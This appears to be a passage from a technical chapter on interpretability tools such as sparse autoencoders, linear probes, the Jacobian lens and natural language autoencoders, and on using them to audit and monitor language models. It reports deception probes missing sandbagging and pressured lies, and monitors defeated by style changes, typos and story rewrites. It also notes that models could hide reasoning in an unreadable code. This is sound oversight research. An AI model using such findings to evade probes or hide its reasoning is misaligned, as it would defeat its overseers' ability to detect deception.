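The precision of a latent is the share of its active cases that have the property in its label. Its recall is the share of cases with the property on which it is active. Suppose a test set contains 900 ordinary lies and 100 false test reports, and the deception latent is active on all the ordinary lies, none of the false reports and 50 honest statements. Its precision is 900 out of 950, or 95 per cent, and its recall is 90 per cent. Both are high, but if an auditor uses the latent on a coding agent, and four out of five of the agent's lies are false test reports, recall falls to 20 per cent.

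A latent's label comes from the passages where the latent has its highest values. Checking the label against those passages tests its precision, since they can show that it is wrong or too broad. Lies on which the latent did not activate are never among those passages, so this check cannot find them.

The tests that score a label typically include about 50 passages where the latent is inactive, but researchers normally choose these at random. If one passage in 10,000 contains a false test report, the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 0.5%. The deception latent would almost certainly get a high score even though it misses false test reports.

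To measure a latent's recall, researchers have to check it on a collection of examples known to have the property. Chanin and colleagues could do this because they knew every word's first letter. Latent 6510 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81. SAEs with few active latents generally had high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many had the reverse. No SAE matched a probe trained on labelled examples. Part of the appeal of an SAE is that it doesn't need labelled examples, but a modest set of known lies would be enough to reveal whether a latent misses many of them and to find the latents that are active on the ones it misses.

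### Same data, different latents

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines what they are. If SAEs found the features that a model really uses, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same vectors in the same order and changed only the seed. The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so they used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the total similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and its dictionary direction both led to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after rescaling both to length one.)

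SAEs with about 33,000 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it.

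Reproducibility also depends on the SAE's design. Earlier studies had found more than 90 per cent agreement on GPT-2, using smaller SAEs with ReLU and the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also got more overlap from L1 training than from TopK, so TopK is less reproducible even though it reconstructs h better.

Unmatched latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The most similar available latent in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. An auditor who finds no latent for a property in one SAE might find one after training another, so a missing latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the property.

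Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Engels and colleagues cite an experiment by Bussmann, Leask and others in which larger SAEs learned some completely new latents and some finer versions of latents in smaller SAEs. The latents are also not basic units. Chanin and colleagues describe another experiment from the same group, in which the researchers trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. The second SAE broke a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

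The disagreement between seeds may be less serious than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in an SAE trained with another seed. Reconstructing h and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable latents. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. As a group, they still covered low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across seeds, but each SAE divided those subspaces into directions differently. The circle of weekdays from the first section shows how this could happen, because it lies in a plane and no pair of directions in that plane is obviously correct.

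This is reassuring if you want a general picture of a model, but less so if you are auditing it for a rare trigger, because a latent that matters a great deal on a few inputs can have very little effect on average.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activation space in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, an SAE can still be a good source of hypotheses. If a researcher uses a latent to hypothesize that a model responds to court citations, and a separate experiment confirms it, it doesn't matter that an SAE trained with another seed would have missed that latent. The seed matters when a researcher counts latents or treats the list as complete.

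### SAEBench

Until 2025, most researchers proposing a new kind of SAE reported mainly that it reconstructed h better at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test whether such gains helped with anything else. They trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | how well the model predicts text from ĥ instead of h |
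| Automated interpretability | whether a latent's description predicts where it is active |
| Sparse probing | whether a single latent can detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | whether first-letter latents miss words that other latents cover |
| RAVEL | whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that people there speak French |
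| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology but no other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether ablating a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether ablating the latents for one category leaves the detection of others intact |

SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs ranked below other designs on reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity, and their lead in separating concepts grew with the size of the dictionary.

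SAEBench compares SAEs with each other, so a high rank doesn't mean an SAE is the right tool. Karvonen and colleagues report that methods without an SAE did better on several tasks. The benchmark also doesn't show how much of a good score comes from what the SAE has learned.

### Good scores from random parts

One way to check a score is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing about language, where there should be little to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on their activation vectors. In many settings, especially with the larger models, these SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction and interpretability to SAEs trained on the normal models.

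Even a transformer with random weights gives the word "cat" the same embedding each time, and its layers can preserve much of the difference between "cat" and other words. An SAE can then learn a latent for "cat", and a language model can describe that latent accurately. In a control run, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, and interpretability scores fell almost to chance.

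Latents from normal and random models did differ in the range of tokens they responded to. In random models, they tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in normal models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Average interpretability scores don't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite an earlier study of chess-playing models in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from the trained networks.

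Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomized parts of the SAE. One version had fixed random dictionary directions. A second had fixed random encoder rows. A third could adjust its dictionary directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, the main comparisons came out like this:

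| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate some of their results when they describe the partly random SAEs as matching the trained ones. Variance explained fell to about 0.6 when either the directions or the encoder were fixed, and only about 30 per cent of the latents with a fixed encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. The version with adjustable directions did best, but it could still learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach about 0.6 with almost any feature direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This version's encoder could also learn when each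 latent should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. Over three training runs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

Even so, a score of 0.72 means much less once a partly random SAE gets 0.69. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case for abandoning them.

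They also tested SAEs on artificial vectors whose true directions they knew. Each vector was a sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When some directions were much more common than others, as features in real text probably are, all four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Real activation vectors may be easier, since 20 active directions in 100 dimensions is crowded. But the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct vectors fairly well while missing most of the directions that make them up, especially the rare ones.

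Causal experiments are a better check than average scores, but they can also be too easy to pass. In RAVEL, a training procedure searches tens of thousands of latents for the combination that best produces the desired edit, and a large random dictionary contains many possible combinations. Chanin and colleagues' test of latent 1085 was harder to pass by chance. They predicted that one component of the latent's direction was responsible for the effect, and if they had been wrong, the effect would have survived the second ablation. Such a result holds for that latent and that word even if another seed would have produced different latents, or if the latent is useless for steering.

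## Probes that detect one property

An auditor who already knows which property to look for can train a probe, a classifier for that property, instead of using a dictionary. A probe needs labelled examples, but it usually detects the property more accurately than an SAE, and it takes almost no extra compute to run because the model has already computed the activation vectors. Google has added probes to Gemini to detect users who want help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has run them on live Claude traffic. The main weakness of a probe is that it learns whatever separates its training examples, which may only be correlated with the property.

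### From labelled examples to an alarm

Suppose we want to detect requests for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts, and label each one 1 if it asks for such help and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the activation vectors from one layer, usually a middle one.
3. Find a vector of weights, w, and a number, b, that make the score w·h + b high for prompts labelled 1 and low for the rest.
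4. Combine the scores of a prompt's tokens into one score, for example by taking their average or their maximum. Some probes use only the last token.
5. Choose a threshold with the help of fresh examples. The probe flags any prompt that scores above it.

To illustrate step 3, let h = (2, 1, −1), w = (1, −0.5, 0.5) and b = −0.5. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. The sigmoid function converts this score to a probability of 62 per cent.

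Lowering the threshold catches more bad prompts but also raises more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many bad prompts when few false alarms are allowed. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with an AUC of 0.96 catches only about 56 per cent of bad prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Catching 95 per cent at that rate requires an AUC of about 0.998.

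### Two ways to choose the weights

Most researchers find w by logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A simpler method is to set w to the average of h over the positive examples minus its average over the negative ones.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give very different directions. Say that h has two entries, and that its average is (2, 3) for deceptive replies and (1, 1) for honest ones. The difference of means is (1, 2), which gives the second entry twice the weight of the first. Suppose also that the second entry mostly depends on the topic, so its standard deviation within each group is 4, compared with 0.5 for the first. If this variation is normally distributed and independent between the two entries, logistic regression with plenty of data will weight each entry by its gap divided by its variance.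 The first entry then gets 32 times the weight of the second. The logistic regression probe has an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the difference of means.

Logistic regression doesn't always work best on real data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared it with the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while the difference of means made better steering vectors. For sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false belief, the difference of means was better at detection and logistic regression made better steering vectors. Bajwa and Poesio think the training data partly explains this reversal.

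### A probe for deception

Safety researchers usually want to detect the intention to deceive, which is harder to label than a false statement. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tried to isolate the intention by changing a model's instructions while keeping its reply the same. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other asks for a deceptive person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues insert the same true statement as the model's reply to both prompts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.

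The training data excludes the last five tokens of each statement, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the", which the model could still finish truthfully or falsely. It also excludes the instruction tokens, because the words "honest" and "deceptive" would reveal the answer. A logistic regression is then trained on the remaining tokens to predict which instruction the model received.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on simple facts, then tested them on much more complicated deception, including a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probes achieved an AUC above 0.96 on test sets like these, which was surprisingly good given their simple training data. But they also made mistakes when combining scores over tokens, relied on spurious correlations, and sometimes flagged completely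 honest replies.

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and got mixed results on ten sets of deceptive and honest replies. They also tried prompt pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The AUCs for four of the sets show the range:

| Test set | Standard prompts | Best specialized prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the prompt explicitly asks for | 0.984 | 0.985 |
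| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts, under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

A score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, because the honest replies mostly scored higher than the lies. The specialized prompts raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers picked the best prompts for each set after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit. The best single pair of prompts for all ten sets reached only 0.721. Across 2,000 probes, prompt wording explained about 71 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with less than 3 per cent for the choice among three layers.

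When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained a separate probe on part of each test set, nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993. The activation vectors therefore contained enough information to separate lies from honest replies, but the standard probe's direction missed much of it. Some of those nine probes may also have used cues specific to their own test set.

### Deception or role-play?

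A probe trained to detect one property may instead detect something correlated with it. If every deceptive example in a dataset involves role-play and no honest one does, a direction for role-play separates the two groups perfectly, even on new examples from the same dataset. Only tests on honest role-play or on lies without role-play would reveal the mistake.

Some deception probes may have been distinguishing factual answers from creative ones rather than detecting deception. Natarajan and colleagues cite follow-up work in which probes like Goldowsky-Dill's often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. An earlier group of probes for true statements failed on simple negations of the statements in their training data.

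One way to test whether a probe detects a correlate instead of the property itself is to include negative examples that share the correlate. In 29 per cent of Bajwa and Poesio's negative examples for sycophancy, the user was right and the model agreed, so a probe that had learned to detect agreement would misclassify them. Another control keeps the wording fixed. In the AI Liar test set, the question and answer are identical in both versions of a scenario, and only the background information in the system prompt determines whether the answer is deceptive.

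Researchers can also test a probe by changing the style of a text but not the property the probe detects. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that trivial style changes defeat current deception probes on Gemma 3 models. *Latent Undertow* (2026) makes a similar claim about ordinary typos. Its probe for malicious requests had an AUC of 0.998 on clean text from the datasets it was trained on, so a high score on such text is little evidence that a probe will work on slightly different text.

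All these controls require someone to think of the correlate first. A dictionary of latents can help identify correlates, but it is a poor replacement for the probe itself.

### Probes built from SAE latents

A researcher can pass h through an SAE, pick the latents that differ most between positive and negative examples, and train a probe on those instead of on h. If latents match real concepts, such a probe should ignore irrelevant details and work better on unfamiliar data. Two studies from early 2025 tested this, and both found that probes trained directly on h were better.

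Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B for *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They then tested the probes on other datasets and on jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE latent did worse, although further training the SAE on chat transcripts narrowed the gap. Probes with five or more latents nearly matched the linear probe on familiar data but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Information lost by the SAE partly explains the weaker results, since probes trained on its reconstruction, ĥ, were slightly worse than probes trained on h.

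In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to five standard methods improves results on 113 classification tasks, including recognizing front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. Including SAE probes among the options made results slightly worse when training data was plentiful, and didn't help when examples were few or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, SAE probes also did no better with wrong labels or unfamiliar data. One latent recognized the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase.

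Their results also show how a weak comparison can make SAEs look good. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. They won on 19.6 per cent when they could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, a form of pooling, while the ordinary probes still used the last token. Once the ordinary probes could also use the whole prompt, SAE probes won on 8.7 per cent. The team wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they found a strong enough alternative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every positive result to pooling, because the studies also differ in their latents, classifiers and baselines.

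Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in a reply to the DeepMind post that these experiments don't test whether SAEs break activation vectors into the right parts. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, since a classifier that depends on few concepts need not generalize better than one that depends on many. This is a fair objection to judging SAEs in general by these results. A latent that classifies well is also weak evidence in an SAE's favor because, as Korznikov and colleagues note, some of the SAE's tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. But both studies favor an ordinary probe for a researcher who has labelled examples and wants a detector.

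### When a dictionary still helps

SAEs are more useful when nobody knows what to label. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Smith and colleagues then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent results.

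Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and AI-written text. An SAE latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The researchers didn't need an SAE to discover this, since an ordinary probe run over 2.8 million tokens of general text also gave its highest scores to punctuation.

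In a grammar dataset, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent for ungrammatical text often did not match the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe also found errors, but the latent was considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the SAE had learned it without seeing the labels.

Marks suggests another use, for cases where researchers know the correlate but have no examples that separate it from the property. If all the nurses in a dataset are women and all the professors are men, no choice of labels will train a probe to ignore gender. A researcher could instead find the latents for gender and ablate them. But in the experiment Marks cites, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

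### Ten thousand false alarms

Most of the behaviour that a safety team wants to detect is rare, so even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe detects 95 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer who blocked everything the probe flagged would block about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

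The usual remedy is a second, slower classifier that checks only the conversations the probe flags, about 1 per cent of the total. Suppose that, like the probe, it detects 95 per cent of harmful conversations and has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, about 90 harmful conversations and 100 harmless ones remain flagged.

But the harmless conversations that reach the second classifier are those that most resemble harmful ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured how much this matters when the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash does the checking. It flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary short prompts as cyberattacks, but 14 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity, such as a request to explain a well-known data breach. If the second classifier has a false-alarm rate of 14 per cent on what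 the probe sends it, the result is much worse:

| Method | Harmful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| With a check, unrelated mistakes | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| With a check, 14% false alarms | 90 | 1,400 | 6% |

A second stage also lets the developer lower the probe's threshold, because a false alarm from the probe triggers one extra check instead of a refusal. The probe can then catch some of the harmful conversations it would otherwise miss.

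### Long prompts in Gemini

A user can hide a short request for a cyberattack in a prompt that contains several whole codebases. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on such prompts, which averaged over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks, because a short request barely changes the average. For example, if a 50-token request scores 3 on each token and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is −0.9998, practically the same as for a harmless prompt.

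Taking the highest token score prevents the rest of a long prompt from diluting a short attack, but it also makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine of them. Kramár and colleagues' best compromise was to average the scores over every stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the tokens that the probe has learned to treat as informative, and then take the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token while still detecting short attacks in long prompts.

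| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

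The ten-token probe needed no long prompts in training. An attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well but cost 22 times as much to train.

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods overall using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The ten-token probe scored 2.64 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.04 per cent, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write that a variant of this probe outperformed all the language models, but they report an error of 2.50 per cent for it, higher than Flash's. Sending Flash the 8 per cent of prompts where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error are wide.

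The most worrying result is in the last column of the table, where the ten-token probe missed 42.5 per cent of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as part of a story. According to the paper, its methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. These findings informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini.

### Screening Claude's replies

Anthropic's system monitors both prompts and the model's replies to detect help with chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that takes the activation vectors from all layers at once and updates its score as Claude writes.

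A probe that scores an exchange token by token is harder to train, because each label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin exactly like a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 per cent there. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the points where the probe's score was highest. A low score at the beginning of a harmful exchange then adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a high score anywhere in a harmless one adds a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one stray token couldn't trigger an alarm. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks.

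The paper estimates that a probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion operations per token.

In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The mistakes of the probe and the classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the classifier more useful as a second stage.

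The researchers ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Even if all those flags were mistakes, the false-alarm rate would be a twentieth of the 1 per cent in the example above.

The probe mainly reduced computation. The system used about an eighth as much as an earlier two-stage version without a probe, although the earlier version refused slightly less traffic (0.036 per cent of it). Used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so it may partly detect a request's topic.

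In about 1,700 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious vulnerability but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The testers were trying to misuse Claude, whose activations had not adapted to the probe. Those activations might adapt if a developer used the probe's score as a training reward.

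## Newer readouts: neurons, the Jacobian lens and descriptions in words

A probe detects only the property its training data is labelled for. An SAE trains without labels, but someone then has to work out what each latent responds to. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods whose output is in words. The Jacobian lens lists the words that an activation vector makes a model more likely to write, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description of the vector. Later that year, a researcher at Goodfire argued that most of a model's own neurons have one main meaning after all, which would reduce the need for a learned dictionary such as an SAE.

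### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to h from a middle layer, as though it were the final vector, and shows which tokens score highest. This needs no training, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one. That assumption is reasonable in late layers, but in earlier ones the resulting list of tokens is often unreadable.

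*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, corrects for the changes between layers. If we change one entry of h slightly and let the model finish its run, the entries of the final vector change slightly too. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one number for each pair of entries. The method has four steps:

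1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its original training text.
2. For each layer, calculate how a small change in h at one token would change the final vector at that token and at every later one.
3. Average these Jacobians over all tokens and prompts. The result is one square matrix, J, for each layer.
4. To read a new activation vector, multiply it by J, apply the model's usual normalization and unembedding, and sort the tokens by score.

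If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is just the logit lens.

Suppose that h has two entries and the vocabulary has two words, "spider" with the unembedding vector (1, 0) and "the" with (0, 1). At some middle layer, h = (0.3, 1) and J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0.5). Leaving out normalization, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.3 and "the" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first computes Jh = (2.3, 0.5), so "spider" gets 2.3 and "the" gets 0.5. The ranking changes because the later layers of this model usually use the second entry of h to raise the score of "spider", which the logit lens doesn't account for. The score of 2.3 is also the dot product of h with (1, 2), the J-lens vector for "spider". Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer.

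The averaging separates what a direction does in general from what it does in one prompt. In a question about legs, a "spider" direction might make "8" more likely. Averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, that effect should mostly cancel out, while the tendency to make "spider" more likely remains. Because step 2 includes later tokens, the lens can also detect words the model might write later.

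The tuned lens, another older method, also has one linear map per layer, but researchers train it to match the model's final output. The Anthropic team found that it tends to show the final answer early, so they preferred even the plain logit lens for finding intermediate steps.

The Jacobian lens does find some of those steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top roughly 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. In the first third of a model the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they show only the next token.

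### Swapping a spider for an ant

A list of plausible words doesn't show that the model uses them. The researchers tested whether it does with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" was in h, swapped the two amounts at every token, and left the rest of h unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

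They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first works out the animal and then uses it. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the "ant" vector might already contain some "6" and the swap inserts the answer rather than changing a step in the reasoning.

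The vocabulary has more tokens than h has dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation vector. To get a meaningful subset, the researchers allow only sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They call the set of these sums the J-space. The part of h in the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance.

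The J-space part seems to matter far more than its small size suggests. For 90 prompts, the researchers represented the intermediate concept as a difference of means, without using the lens. They split this direction into a J-space part, with about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and the remainder, then swapped each separately.

| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
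| J-lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept's direction | 61% |
| Remainder of the direction | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The remainder had some effect, but the last row shows that most of that effect depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

A second test checked whether different computations read the same vector. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst, and in most failures the original word was only weakly present in h. A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret, since the model may not use the J-space for that task, or the J-lens vector may poorly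 match how the model represents the word.

### Computations that the lens misses

Some tasks do not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the lens readings for both tasks, but only the question about authors depended on it.

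In another test, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers instead asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared in the readings at 20 tokens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

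An auditor who had only the lens readings from the first task would wrongly conclude that the model was not counting. The auditor could miss a more important habit in the same way, if the model can carry it out without having to report on it or reason about it. The lens reads what the model could readily put into words, so an empty reading is weak evidence of absence.

The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. According to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, Claude could still write fluently, classify sentences and answer simple factual questions, but it could no longer make multi-step inferences, summarize or compose rhymes. The lens may therefore be more useful for monitoring deliberate planning than routine behaviour.

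The standard lens also has entries only for single tokens, and many concepts take several. The paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement called the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token position equal weight in the average, even where the gradients are very noisy. The new version groups the activation vectors at each layer into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. It also changes how the gradients are calculated and filters out spurious words. It still uses one matrix per layer and reads h through the model's vocabulary, so it can replace the original directly. In its developers' tests it was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

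### An autoencoder that works in English

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "User", "Russian" and "English" could mean that the user is Russian and writing in English, or that the user wants a translation. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce whole sentences instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues applied them to three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method.

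An NLA has the same goal as an SAE, to compress h and rebuild it, but the compressed form is text. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description. It has the original model's layers up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map, and its output is ĥ, an estimate of h.
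3. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the process as a round trip from activation to text and back. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because gradients can't pass back through the discrete tokens of its text. When training NLAs on open models, the researchers had the verbalizer write several descriptions of the same vector and rewarded those that let the reconstructor copy the vector most accurately.

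This training does not reward the description for being true, or even readable. The two models could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text turned into nonsense while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers used a warm start. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read a piece of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it, then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from h and the reconstructor to recover h from them. After the warm start, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent. Penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing also helped keep the text readable.

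Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contained a code by shuffling the points in each one, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French. These changes should have broken a code that depended on particular words or their order, but the reconstructions got only slightly worse.

### Does the description match the vector?

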